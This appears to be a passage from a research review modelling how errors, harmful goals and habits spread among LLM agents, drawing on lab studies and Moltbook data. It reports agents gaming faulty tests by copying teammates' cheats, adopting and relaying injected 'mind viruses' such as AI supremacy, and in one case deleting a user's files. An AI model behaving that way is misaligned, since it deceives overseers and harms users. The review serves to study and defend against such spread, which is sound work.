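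The network can still affect how a claim spreads after the start. In simulations with 500 runs per setting, an outbreak meant that at least seven of the 32 agents adopted the claim. With a fixed budget and R = 1.2 throughout, the chance of an outbreak varied from 16 to 28 per cent depending on the number of links. With fixed exposure per link and q = 1/3, the chance rose from 5 per cent at 16 links to 20 per cent at 30.

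Which version suits a team depends on how its messages travel. A message in a shared channel reaches every reader in full, however many there are. An agent that can write to only one colleague per round has to divide a fixed number of messages among its colleagues. The values that Xie and colleagues fitted lie between these two cases. β fell from 0.92 in the chain to 0.37 in the mesh, whereas dividing a fixed number of messages among four readers instead of one would have cut it to 0.23.

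### A test with six agents

Niu and colleagues also ran a test with a live model, grok-4.3. Six agents answered 36 invented questions, each with two possible answers. Every agent had a private source that supported the right answer, with a stated reliability between 0.74 and 0.90. A seed reported the wrong answer, and the prompt gave that report a reliability of 0.80. Each question ran on three networks: a cycle with two neighbours per agent, a denser network with four, and a complete network with five.

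The seed converted an average of 0.667, 1.333 and 1.667 neighbours in the three networks. In each network, one third of the exposed neighbours adopted the claim, so the increase came entirely from more neighbours being exposed, as a model with constant exposure per link predicts.

However, the experiment's design guaranteed the one third. In all 420 decisions, grok-4.3 followed the stated reliabilities. The agents whose private sources were rated 0.74 and 0.78 adopted the false answer, the agent with the 0.80 source said it was unsure, and the other three kept the right answer. Two of the six agents could therefore be persuaded, and because the researchers rotated the reliabilities evenly through all the positions, the three averages had to be 2/3, 4/3 and 5/3. Niu and colleagues describe the experiment as a controlled test of instruction-following, not an estimate of how readily agents spread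 ordinary errors.

On 12 of the questions, the cascade ran to its end, and its reach was the share of the five other agents that ever adopted the claim. To predict reach with a cascade model, suppose each link gives an adopter one independent chance of 1/3 to convert its neighbour. On the cycle, the claim travels one step from the seed with probability 1/3, two steps with probability 1/9 and three with probability 1/27, in each direction. Counting both routes around the cycle to each agent, the expected reach is about 0.20. On the complete network it is 0.69, because an agent that resists the seed faces another attempt from every other agent that adopts.

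Now suppose resistance depends on the agent rather than the link. Each agent is persuadable with probability 1/3 and responds the same way however many colleagues try to convert it.

| Network | Independent links | Persuadable agents | Observed reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cycle | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.200 |
| Four neighbours each | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.333 |
| Complete | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.333 |

Results on the cycle cannot distinguish the two rules because few agents there hear from more than one adopter. On the denser networks, only the rule with persuadable agents comes close to the observed results. That rule is a case of the general threshold model, with f equal to 1/3 for any non-empty set of adopting neighbours, but it is not an independent cascade.

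But the design ruled out the higher figures in advance, because the researchers queried each agent only once, when the claim first reached it. On the complete network, all five agents received the seed's report together and gave their only answer before anyone else had adopted the claim. The final reach therefore had to equal the first generation, the agents who adopted the claim directly from the seed, which averaged 1.667 out of 5, or 0.333. When each agent had four neighbours, only the agent opposite the seed could add to the first generation, so the average reach could not exceed 0.47.

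Even the match on the cycle was partly due to the layout. The published results imply that the two persuadable agents were always neighbors, which helped the claim spread two steps. If the researchers had placed them at random, the expected reach would have been 0.16. A better test of independent links would query the agents again after each new adopter's message and omit the stated reliabilities, which gave grok-4.3 a rule to follow.

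### Why so few hubs can overturn a convention

The number of links does explain a result in much larger networks. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026) used the naming game, in which pairs of agents try to choose the same word. They could simulate up to 100,000 agents because they used the probabilities with which four models choose each word after any recent history of play, rather than calling a live model for each move.

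They then measured how many committed agents it takes to overturn an established word among 10,000 agents. On the network with the largest hubs, the median share needed was 3 per cent when the committed agents were the best connected, 16 per cent when their positions were random and 35 per cent when they were the least connected.

These three figures correspond to nearly the same number of links. The average agent had 8.64 links. The best-connected 2.5 per cent averaged 54.8, so the top 3 per cent held about 18 per cent of all link ends. A random 16 per cent of agents holds 16 per cent of link ends. The least connected 35 per cent had four or five links each, or about 17 per cent of link ends. In each case, an ordinary agent therefore meets a committed one in roughly a sixth of its games.

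That calculation works because the simulation picked links at random, so every link carried the same number of games. If each agent started the same number of games instead, agents in the best-connected group would play about five times as many games as those in the least-connected group, rather than 12.6 times as many. Hubs would lose much of their advantage, for the same reason that a fixed sender budget removes the effect of extra links on R.

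Other results depend on more than the number of links. Populations of most models were easier to overturn on a network than when everyone could meet everyone. The network occasionally changed which word won. Populations of GPT-4o agents choosing between "tall" and "short" nearly always settled on "tall" when everyone could meet, but on "short" when each agent had four fixed neighbours. A cascade model that follows one word from a seed cannot predict this, because both words start out in use and compete.

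### Links also carry corrections

Competition between false and true answers also matters in working teams, because a link that spreads errors can also spread corrections. Niu and colleagues included this benefit by requiring each agent to reach a target accuracy. An agent takes a majority vote of its own answer and its neighbours' answers, each right with probability 0.65. It needs 16 neighbours to be right 90 per cent of the time. With τ = 0.12 and q = 1/3, errors die out as long as every agent has fewer than 25 links, so any number from 16 to 24 satisfies both conditions. With q = 2/3, R is 1.28 at 16 links, so no network satisfies both.

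The vote assumes that the answers are independent, so if the agents share a base model, even a complete network might miss the target.

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, measured the harm and the benefit separately. Six GPT-3.5 agents answered multiple-choice questions in a fixed order. In the densest network, each agent could read the output of every earlier agent, and the researchers removed links at random until only a chain was left. For each network, they made one agent give a wrong answer on 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, and gave one agent the right answer on 500 that the team had got wrong. Their score reflects how often changing one agent's answer reversed the team's result.

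Wrong answers had the most effect in the densest network, and the score was up to 19 per cent lower in the chain. But right answers also had the most effect in the densest network, by 10.5 per cent. The team was most accurate with a moderate number of links.

The scoring understates how much density matters because it weights each agent's result by 1/√d, where d is the agent's number of links. Every agent in the densest network has a weight of 0.45, while agents in the chain average 0.80. If all agents within a network were equally influential, the chain's 19 per cent lower score would mean that one agent's error changed the result less than half as often there as in the densest network. However, *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) notes that the researchers chose the questions separately for each network, so some of the difference may come from the questions.

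The growth condition cannot predict any of this. None of these networks has loops, so the spectral radius is zero for all of them, from the chain to the densest network. A modeller would have to trace the routes from each agent to the final answer.

In a later test with GPT-4o, Shen and colleagues gave one agent malicious instructions. Chains and trees did badly, losing up to 11.8 per cent of their accuracy, although the chain had previously been the most resistant to errors. Without an attack, average accuracy across six benchmarks was 84.5 per cent for the chain, 82.2 for the complete network and 85.3 for a random one, so the gain from moderate density was small.

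### Sparse teams that fail and dense teams that recover

Chains also did worst in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024). The researchers made one agent faulty in each of six existing systems, by rewriting its instructions or inserting errors into its messages. Performance fell by 23.7 per cent in linear systems, where work passes along a chain, by 10.5 per cent in flat ones, where all agents talk to each other, and by 5.5 per cent in hierarchical ones, where a higher-level agent sees the work of several others. The paper's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchical systems, 12.1 and 9.2 per cent for the two kinds of fault, so the exact gap is uncertain.

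Counting links would predict the opposite order for chains and flat teams. The chains did badly because the faulty agent wrote the code or the solution, and everything downstream depended on its work. A judge who sees two competing solutions can pick the better one. A cascade model could represent some of this by giving the judge a lower β, but it would also have to include the quality of the alternative.

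The six systems also differ in their roles, instructions and number of agents, so the comparison doesn't isolate the network's effect. One result from a single linear system, a three-agent coding team, suggests that the agents' behaviour may matter more. A faulty coder reduced the team's score from 76.2 to 43.3 or 40.9, depending on the kind of fault. When Huang and colleagues told the agents to challenge what they received, without changing any links, the scores recovered to 70.7 and 72.0.

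Some inserted errors improved the results. In one case, the inserted error was so conspicuous that another agent asked for a correction, and the coder then fixed an older mistake as well. In a cascade model, an extra seed can never reduce the expected number of adopters. But the model follows only one error, so it can't represent a case like this, where one error helped to remove another.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares five arrangements across 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, with equal computing budgets. It reports an "error amplification" factor for each. The last column below, calculated from the success rates, compares each arrangement's failures with those of a single agent.

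| Arrangement | Error amplification | Success rate | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents, outputs combined | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| All agents exchange messages | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Central coordinator | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |
| Coordinator plus some peer links | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |

The factor of 17.2 comes from the one team whose agents never communicate, so it cannot reflect errors spreading from one agent to another. A program joined their outputs without checking them. Kim and colleagues estimated the factor from the tokens each team used, as a measure of the extra work that coordination failures cause, not as a count of wrong answers. It did not significantly predict performance on its own once they had accounted for other measures, such as efficiency.

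The success rates are more useful here. On average, teams in which all the agents exchanged messages failed slightly less often than a single agent, and unconnected teams failed most often. Results varied widely between tasks. For example, a central coordinator raised performance by 81 per cent in financial analysis but halved it in a planning game. Still, the averages don't support the idea that more links generally mean more errors in the final result.

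### A threshold that almost any network exceeds

Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, claims that the same agents resist contagion in a chain but cascade when fully connected. Contagion here meant a change in how agents answered questions, rather than the spread of false claims. Each agent had five methods of answering, such as reasoning step by step or citing evidence, with a weight that set how often it used each one. Another agent compared two of its answers, and the winning method's weight rose by 8 per cent while the losing method's fell by 4 per cent. After 20 rounds, Liu measured how far the weights had moved and treated the relative change as one agent's influence on the other.

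With GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude as the three agents, the influence matrix had a spectral radius of 1.296, above the supposed cascade threshold of 1. The influences between agents are too small to produce this value on their own. A spectral radius cannot exceed the largest row sum, and no influence between two agents in the published matrix exceeds 0.185. Each row has two such influences, which add up to at most 0.37, so at least one diagonal entry, which represents an agent's influence on itself, must be about 0.93 or more.

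Liu set every diagonal entry to 1 by definition. In Xie and colleagues' equation, this would amount to setting the recovery rate, δ, to zero, so any positive influence in a fully connected team would count as growth. Liu concedes that the test is "nearly tautological" and recommends removing the diagonal in future work. Without it, the radius is 0.296 for the mixed team and 0.391 for three DeepSeek agents. Both values are well below 1, although Liu maintains that the classification survives the change.

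The comparison with the chain has a similar problem, because it uses a different statistic. For the chain, Liu multiplied the influences along three steps, which in one run gave 0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191 = 0.0055. Multiplying by numbers below 1 makes the product smaller at each step, so this could not have shown a cascade. Liu cited a fall of 0.9 to 1.6 per cent in the entropy of the agents' weights, a measure of how evenly they use the five methods, as confirmation of the cascade in the fully connected team. But the agents started with equal weights, which give the maximum entropy, so any change would have lowered it.

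The measured influences may not reflect the evaluators' preferences. When Liu replaced the evaluators with coin flips, which have no preferences, the average influence was 0.169, compared with 0.149 for the real evaluators in the mixed team. The coin-flip matrix also exceeded the threshold, with a spectral radius of about 1.19.

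## Does misbehaviour spread like a false fact?

When an agent adopts a goal or a harmful habit rather than a false claim, its behaviour changes, which complicates a cascade model in two ways. The agent may recognise the goal as harmful and refuse it, even if it would accept a false fact from the same sender. The goal may also include an instruction to recruit others, whereas the planner's pandas error reaches the reviewer only because it is part of the work. The transmission probability, β, therefore combines the chance that an adopter passes the goal on with the chance that the recipient accepts it.

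### Copying and persuasion

Classical models suit systems that copy text without any agent having to agree with it. If a shared memory stores messages and returns them word for word, β depends mostly on how often agents retrieve them. *Agent Smith* (2024) was an early study that modelled agents with an epidemic equation, in simulations where harmful content spread through their stored memories.

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied persuasion instead. They call an idea or goal a mind virus if it leads the agents that adopt it to pass it on. They put six agents on a shared coding project for 30 turns each. One agent, the seed, had a mind virus in its instructions and could only message the others. The ideas ranged from fairly benign, such as devotion to whale conservation, to harmful, such as the supremacy of AI over people. A language model then scored each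 agent's memory file from 0 to 3, and an agent counted as infected only if its file scored 3, for clearly advocating the idea. This measure excludes mere repetition, but it would miss an agent that acted on the goal without writing about it.

Harmful ideas generally spread less than benign ones. Agents running on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 32B and Gemini 3 Flash adopted the idea of AI supremacy, while those running on Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did not. Adoption was also low when the seed could write to only one colleague, who then had to persuade the other four. A cascade model predicts part of the drop in adoption. With β = 0.6, a seed that can reach all five colleagues converts three on average, while one that must go through an intermediary converts 0.6 + 0.6 × 4 × 0.6 = 2.04.

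A second experiment helps explain why the second step is difficult. Papadopoulos and colleagues arranged agents in chains of brief encounters, each between an infected agent and a new one. They erased the conversation after each encounter, so the mind virus could survive only in the new agent's files, one of which supplied part of the agent's standing instructions. The researchers chose mind viruses that had already spread well in trials, and most of them asked for a specific action.

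| Agent carrying the mind virus | Infected its partner | Did not pass it on | Partner did not adopt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original seed | 61% | 1% | 38% |
| Later agent, stored in its standing instructions | 55% | 23% | 22% |
| Later agent, stored only in another file | 17% | 68% | 14% |

When the carrier did pass the mind virus on, the partner adopted it in 62, 71 and 55 per cent of cases respectively. Later partners were about as easy to persuade as the first ones, but later carriers often failed to mention it, especially if they had coding tasks. A modeller who saw only the falling infection rate might wrongly conclude that the new agents were more resistant.

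Of the later carriers, 88 per cent had the mind virus in their standing instructions, which gives an average β of about 0.50. At that rate, the number of infections grows if each infected agent meets more than two new ones. After a small drop at the second encounter, infection rates stayed roughly constant, as a fixed β predicts, largely because the agents copied the text word for word. When agents restated an ideology in their own words, it sometimes kept spreading at the same rate while its original content faded, so a count of infected agents would not show that the original goal had almost disappeared.

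### Learning to cheat from one example

A bad habit can also spread without any request to pass it on. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade code written specially to pass a test, and agents could report the fault instead. A shared record showed teammates' earlier code and whether the system had accepted it. The table shows how often agents cheated for each number of accepted cheats in the record. The last column gives the rate predicted by Goldenberg and colleagues' formula, 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)^k, with p and q taken from the first two columns.

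| Model | No cheats | One | Three | Three, predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% | almost 100% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% | 68% | 89% |

These curves are steepest at the start, unlike the S-shaped curves for many claims. One example is usually enough, perhaps because it supplies a working method and a second adds little. For gpt-5.6-terra, further examples add even less than they would if each were an independent attempt to induce cheating. This could happen if the model is easily led to cheat on some problems but doesn't cheat on others, however many examples it sees.

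The method is only part of the explanation, because the system's approval also mattered. In one experiment, 96 per cent of agents copied an accepted cheat, but only 68 per cent did so when the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance. Honest teammates could also make cheating more likely. When the record showed six honest agents failing the test, 14 per cent of agents cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. In both the independent cascade model and a threshold model, however, only neighbours who have already adopted a behaviour can encourage others to adopt it.

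Vaid also placed a single cheater in networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours. On one problem, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later. But only the planted cheater's six neighbours could have seen a cheat before that first round, and they made up at most 3 per cent of the 191 agents free to choose. Most of the early cheating must have had another cause, such as seeing honest neighbours fail. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 submissions contained a cheat, so a β estimated from the first problem would have been useless for the second.

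Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026), in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, ran a similar test in which a scripted teammate said that it had cheated, said that it had reported the faulty test, or said nothing. Across seven models, 62.9 per cent of agents cheated with a silent teammate and 66.2 per cent with a cheating one. These figures suggest that the cheating message converted about 9 per cent of the agents that would otherwise have stayed honest (β = 0.09), but this average does not describe several of the models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's cheating rate rose from 78 per cent with a silent teammate to 98 per cent with a cheating one, which implies a conversion rate of about 92 per cent, and fell to 45 per cent when the teammate said that it had reported the test. GPT-5.6 Sol always cheated and never read the message, and the two Claude models never cheated.

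Ozer and colleagues found no clear evidence that the other agents then spread cheating among themselves. Only 60 of the 1,260 agents posted anything in the team chat, so most cheats stayed private. In Vaid's experiments, the record automatically published every agent's code. So the two systems could produce very different cascades even if each exposure were equally likely to lead to adoption in both.

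### Attitudes and cooperation

Attitudes are harder to fit into a yes-or-no model. The table gives fuller results from Chang and colleagues' games, measured as the change in an ordinary player's questionnaire score for Machiavellianism.

| Model | All players ordinary | One malicious, one benevolent | Instructions repeated | Instructions and traits repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.38 | −0.02 |
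| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.04 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | −0.09 | −0.08 | 0.07 | −0.19 |

The other players' influence, the gap between the first two columns, was 0.30 for Llama and close to zero for gpt-oss and Qwen. The last two columns also come from games with a malicious and a benevolent player. Repeating the ordinary player's instructions during the game increased the drift, possibly because those instructions described it as a competitive game player. Adding statements of traits that the model had strongly endorsed before the game removed most of the drift. These results come from questionnaire answers, which may not match what the agents would do in a working team.

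Cooperation can spread as well. In *You Only Align Once*, Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3-14B agent on arguments for cooperation and put it in a team with four untrained copies of the model. Over ten rounds, two teams each voted on whether to cooperate with the other or exploit it. One trained agent raised the cooperation rate from 24.8 to 62.2 per cent. Some of that increase comes from the trained agent's own vote. A single guaranteed vote for cooperation would raise the rate to about 45 per cent if the untrained agents voted independently and none were persuaded.

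To isolate persuasion, Hsing and colleagues had the trained agents state their votes without giving reasons. The rate with one trained agent then fell to 38 per cent. But it was only 50 per cent with three or four, even though three votes are a majority in a team of five. The two teams' combined payoff was exactly zero in those cases, as happens when one team always cooperates and the other never does. Either the restriction changed how the trained agents voted, or the rate includes an opposing team that always defected. The 38 per cent is therefore not a reliable measure of how much the arguments add. In a Llama population, one agent trained to argue for defection reduced cooperation from 62 to 13 per cent, which is better evidence that conduct can spread in either direction.

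The effect depended heavily on how the agents communicated. In teams of ten, where everyone heard every argument, one trained agent raised cooperation from about 41 to 99 per cent. By contrast, Ju and colleagues found that false facts spread less as the group grew. In a separate trading simulation, where 100 agents met in pairs, good conduct reached the trained agents' partners but hardly spread further. Untrained agents completed about 80 per cent of their trades with trained ones. With each other, they completed 35 per cent when no trained agents were present and 38 per cent when half the population was trained.

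### Groups that depart from their members' preferences

De Marzo and colleagues use "misalignment" more broadly, for a group that settles on an opinion its members would not reach if they started evenly split. For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60 per cent of the opinion pairs could produce such a consensus. Their equation also predicted how many permanent supporters it would take to tip a group, and in some cases fewer than one for every ten ordinary agents was enough. These predictions are impressive given that they were based on responses measured one agent at a time. But the agents only chose between labels, and nobody asked them to do anything that safety training teaches models to refuse.

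Group size can change the direction of a bias as well as its strength. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated the naming game with pairs of words. Llama agents individually preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more favoured "gay". Once groups were large enough, those that reached agreement always chose the same word, though the size required ranged from two agents to about 10,000. A classical model that gave each agent one fixed bias failed to predict many outcomes. Flint and colleagues predicted the outcomes for large groups accurately by using each language model's measured responses, as Passaro and colleagues did.

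### Can immunity be written as zero susceptibility?

An agent in a cascade model is immune if β is zero on every link that leads to it. Papadopoulos and colleagues came close to producing this immunity by adding a short warning to the agents' standing instructions. The warning described mind viruses and told agents not to comply with requests to do something and pass the request on. This stopped the action-based mind viruses almost completely. The researchers then tested more than 150 new messages on Claude Haiku 4.5 agents that had the warning, and none spread past the first recipient. In rare cases the recipient carried out the action but refused to pass the message on, so a model would need separate probabilities for acting and transmitting.

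This immunity depends on the message. In the coding teams, GPT-5.4 rejected AI supremacy but adopted the cause of AI welfare. In the chains, it was about as susceptible as Claude Haiku 4.5 to messages that requested an action. Haiku never spread the harmful ideologies but did spread some harmful actions, including deleting a user's files. The warning probably works so well because these messages spread only if they include an explicit request to pass them on, which is easy to recognise. A cheat in a teammate's code contains no such request, and Vaid's agents copied it even though their instructions prohibited it.

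Warnings from teammates only partly protected Vaid's agents. After an honest teammate's warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the record showed an unlabelled cheat, but 82 per cent did so when the system had already accepted the cheat.

Some models appear immune even without a warning. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of Vaid's trials in which it could see an accepted cheat. That result is still compatible with a β of up to about 3.5 per cent. Such a rate would be too low for cheating to spread widely among agents with six neighbours each, but not if each agent's work reached 30 others. The result also may not hold for the whole Claude family, since Vaid cites a study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

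Setting β to zero also leaves out that immune agents can cure others. In many of the encounters, an agent with the warning persuaded its infected partner to remove the mind virus from its own instructions. In a classical model, an immune agent only blocks transmission, and the sender stays infected and can try to infect its next contact. To include these cures, the recovery rate, δ, would have to rise with the number of immune agents an infected agent meets.

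## What do records of real agent populations show?

In laboratory studies of misbehaviour, researchers choose which agent starts with an idea and control what the others read. Nobody has that control over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Moltbook is organised like Reddit, with topical forums called submolts, but only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote. A person sets up each agent, writes its instructions and usually runs it on OpenClaw, an open-source program that wakes the agent every few hours to read the site and decide whether to post. Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026, according to a Reuters report cited in *Form Without Function* (2026).

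*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments by about 185,000 active agents on Moltbook, up to 6 October 2026. Activity peaked at launch, with nearly 124,000 active agents a week, and has since fallen more than tenfold. Moltbook reported 1.5 million registered agents, but the security firm Wiz found that about 17,000 people controlled them, an average of 88 agents each.

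### Why the order of posts proves little

If one agent uses a phrase an hour after another, it may have copied the phrase. The two agents may also run on the same base model, have similar instructions, be reacting to the same news, or belong to someone who told both to use the phrase. The public archives don't include the agents' private instructions or the names of their base models.

Suppose somebody tells 88 agents to promote a new token, and each agent posts when it wakes, at evenly spaced times over a four-hour cycle. In the first 24 minutes, 10 per cent of the agents post. Halfway through the cycle, 44 have posted, and 20 per cent of the remaining agents post in the next 24 minutes. The remaining agents' chance of posting has doubled as their exposure to earlier posts increased, although no agent has influenced another.

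*Attraction, Not Adaptation* (Li, Han et al., 2026) cites a proof that observational studies generally cannot separate contagion from homophily, the tendency of similar individuals to associate. *Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer et al., 2026) similarly argues that a post's text and timing cannot show whether a person directed the agent, because a hidden instruction could have produced both. The paper allows one exception, which is that an agent probably acted on its own if it reacted to an event faster than a person could write an instruction. A slower reaction is consistent with either explanation.

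### Cascades of two words

Yee and Koh (2026), in *Benchmarking Emergent Coordination in Large-Scale LLM Populations*, found 10,323 cascades among 90,704 Moltbook agents between 28 January and 20 February. They defined a cascade as a set of posts that share a sequence of two to five words used by at least two agents. The earliest post is the seed, and every later one counts as an adoption. Of the cascades, 10,000 were repeated text, 317 concerned skills and six concerned behaviour. They concluded that contagion saturates, meaning that each further exposure adds less to the chance of adoption.

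A shared two-word phrase, such as "my human", is weak evidence that one agent copied another. Li (2026) found in *The Moltbook Illusion* that 17.2 per cent of early posts used this phrase for an agent's owner, and traced it to the platform's own instruction file. An agent could pick it up there without reading anyone else's posts.

Templated posts are a bigger problem. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *MoltNet* that 57.2 per cent of the posts in Moltbook's first month were commands in a token-trading scheme called mbc-20. On 9 February, which falls within the period Yee and Koh studied, agents posted 356,389 of these commands, making up 96 per cent of that day's posts. If Yee and Koh's archive contains the same posts, some of their largest cascades may consist of agents entering trading commands.

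Yee and Koh also found that cascade sizes follow a heavy-tailed distribution with an exponent of 2.57. Above a size of about 100, cascades of at least ten times a given size are about 37 times rarer than cascades of at least that size. A cascade model can produce a heavy tail, but so can ordinary language, because in any large collection of text a few phrases are extremely common and most are rare.

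The shape of a discussion is better evidence of how it grew than its size is. In a critical branching process, each message produces one reply on average, and a discussion's depth and width both grow with the square root of its size. If the number of comments rises from 25 to 100, both should double. De Marzo, Marin and Garcia estimate that on Moltbook, depth grows by only about 15 per cent, while width grows by a factor of 4.6. Large discussions there therefore come mainly from many agents answering the original post rather than from long chains of replies. Replying to a claim is not the same as adopting it, but the heavy tail of discussion sizes clearly doesn't require such chains.

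### Recalculating the exposure curve

To support the claim of saturation, Yee and Koh fitted a logistic regression to the probability of adoption after k exposures:

log odds = −4.88 + 0.328k − 0.0074k².

They take the negative last coefficient as a sign of diminishing returns. But it describes the log odds, and a probability can accelerate while the growth of its log odds slows. The table converts the coefficients into probabilities, assuming k is a raw count. The second row shows independent attempts with the same probabilities at zero and five exposures.

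| Exposures | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published coefficients | 0.8% | 3.2% | 8.8% | 16.5% | 21.8% |
| Independent attempts | 0.8% | 3.2% | 5.5% | 7.8% | 10.0% |

The first five exposures add 2.4 percentage points to the fitted probability, the next five add 5.6 and the five after that add 7.7. The effect of each additional exposure starts to shrink only after about 13. The fitted probability falls beyond 22 exposures, but a curve with a negative squared term must eventually fall, so this isn't good evidence that further exposure to a phrase lowers the actual probability.

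Saturation would have been consistent with the classical models. Yee and Koh represent simple contagion by a straight line, but when each exposure has an independent chance of causing transmission, each additional exposure raises the total probability by less than the one before. The recalculated curve looks more like the S-shaped curves from the laboratory. That shape would be evidence of reinforcement if researchers had assigned the exposures at random.

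On Moltbook, agents are exposed more often to popular phrases. Suppose exposure has no effect, and agents use common phrases with a probability of 20 per cent and rare ones with a probability of 1 per cent. If common phrases make up 1 per cent of the cases with no exposures and 80 per cent of those with fifteen, the rate of use rises from 1.2 to 16.2 per cent. Differences between phrases can therefore produce the whole increase.

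Yee and Koh's second analysis, unlike their first, associates repeated exposure with less adoption. They fitted a Cox model, which estimates how quickly agents adopt, to 100 of the cascades, and each additional exposure was associated with a 47 per cent lower adoption rate. After five exposures, the rate would be 4 per cent of its starting value, whereas the logistic regression gives a probability of adoption about four times its starting value. Yee and Koh describe both results as saturation, but saturation means that later exposures add less, not that they reduce adoption. A likely explanation for the lower rate is that agents inclined to use a phrase do so early and leave the comparison, so those that accumulate many exposures without using it are mostly agents that never would.

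### A reproduction number that cannot fall below one

Zerhoudi and colleagues studied mentions of 47 capabilities, such as using GitHub, trading or attacking other agents with hidden instructions, in 370,737 posts from Moltbook's first twelve days. They estimated reproduction numbers with the formula

R = 1 / (1 − f).

The formula R = 1/(1 − f) comes from the SIS model. When the share of adopters holds steady at f, each adopter produces on average one new adopter before it recovers. Only a share 1 − f of its contacts can still adopt, so R(1 − f) = 1. The formula assumes that the spread is already sustaining itself, so it can't test whether R is above 1. If 1 per cent of agents mentioned a capability independently, with no spread between them, the formula would still give an R of about 1.01.

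Zerhoudi and colleagues concede that any mention of a category puts its R above one "by construction" and stress the differences between categories. But those differences only restate how many agents mentioned each category. Their f is the share of agents that mentioned a category at any time in the twelve days, so it can only grow as the period gets longer. They calculated f among the 18,350 agents that mentioned at least one capability. Among all 46,872 agents, the highest R drops from 3.53 to 1.39.

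They also modelled the effect of reducing transmission and concluded that the spread would still be hard to suppress. Their most extreme scenario combined a 70 per cent cut in β with faster recovery. The table compares their results with predictions from their stated rule that R falls in proportion to β. These predictions leave out faster recovery, which would lower R further.

| Capabilities | Share of agents (f) | R | Published R after the cut | R × 0.3 |
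|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual-use | 72% | 3.53 | 1.12 | 1.06 |
| Benign | 57% | 2.33 | 1.09 | 0.70 |
| Risky | 21% | 1.26 | 1.03 | 0.38 |

The published values match a different calculation, which reduces f to 15 per cent of its original value and then reapplies the formula. That calculation can never give a result below 1, however effective the intervention. Under the stated rule, the benign and risky categories would die out.

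A test of timing gives better evidence. Zerhoudi and colleagues shuffled the times of the mentions 1,000 times without changing which agent posted in which submolt. If mentions spread from agent to agent, the real ones should cluster in time more than the shuffled ones. Mentions of benign and especially dual-use capabilities did (p = 0.005 and p < 0.001), but mentions of risky ones did not (p = 0.993). The timing data therefore don't support the claim that dangerous techniques spread among agents. Even for the other two categories, a product launch could produce the same clusters, as could similar prompts, which Zerhoudi and colleagues acknowledge as a possible explanation.

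### People behind the agents

Li tried to separate agents acting on their own from those that people were prompting. An agent on a timer should post at regular intervals, while prompting by hand makes them irregular. For each agent, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the mean gap. Of 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed 15.3 per cent as autonomous (a ratio below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (above 1.0).

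These shares are rough. An agent that wakes on schedule but posts at a random one in ten of those times would score about 0.95 without any human involvement. Moltbook also went offline for about 44 hours in early February. If the outage is counted as a gap between posts, an agent that posted 20 times, exactly four hours apart except for the outage, would score about 1.5 and be classed as human-influenced.

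Li uses the shutdown to check the method, but gives two accounts of the restart that are hard to reconcile. Owners had to log their agents in again, and 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. Yet Li also reports that the share of agents with regular timing rose from 9.2 per cent before the shutdown to 47.9 per cent in the days after it, supposedly because these agents needed no manual reconfiguration.

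Evidence of human involvement is stronger for particular events. Four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on one day. When they commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggests a single operator. A threshold model that counted accounts would treat them as four independent endorsements.

Li also traced six themes that had attracted press attention, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a mock religion called Crustafarianism. None clearly began with an agent that posted at regular intervals. On average, 91 per cent of this material appeared in new posts rather than replies, which looks more like broadcasting than persuasion in conversation. People may still have started these themes and agents may have spread them, since an agent can read one post and imitate it in another.

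### Joining a group or changing in it

A forum can become more uniform without any agent changing its behavior. Suppose 50 of its 100 agents use a certain phrase. If ten agents that don't use it leave each week and ten that do join, 80 agents will use it after three weeks. Anyone who fitted a cascade model to these totals would wrongly count the 30 additional users as conversions.

Li, Han and colleagues found signs of this process in 42 submolts over 18 weeks. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 submolts and significantly less alike in eight. In the 12 that converged, the posts of agents active for at least ten weeks did not become significantly more alike. Newcomers' first posts, however, were already more similar to the submolt they joined (0.47 on average) than to a randomly chosen other submolt (0.34). Agents that wrote like the rest of their submolt also stayed slightly longer,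 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

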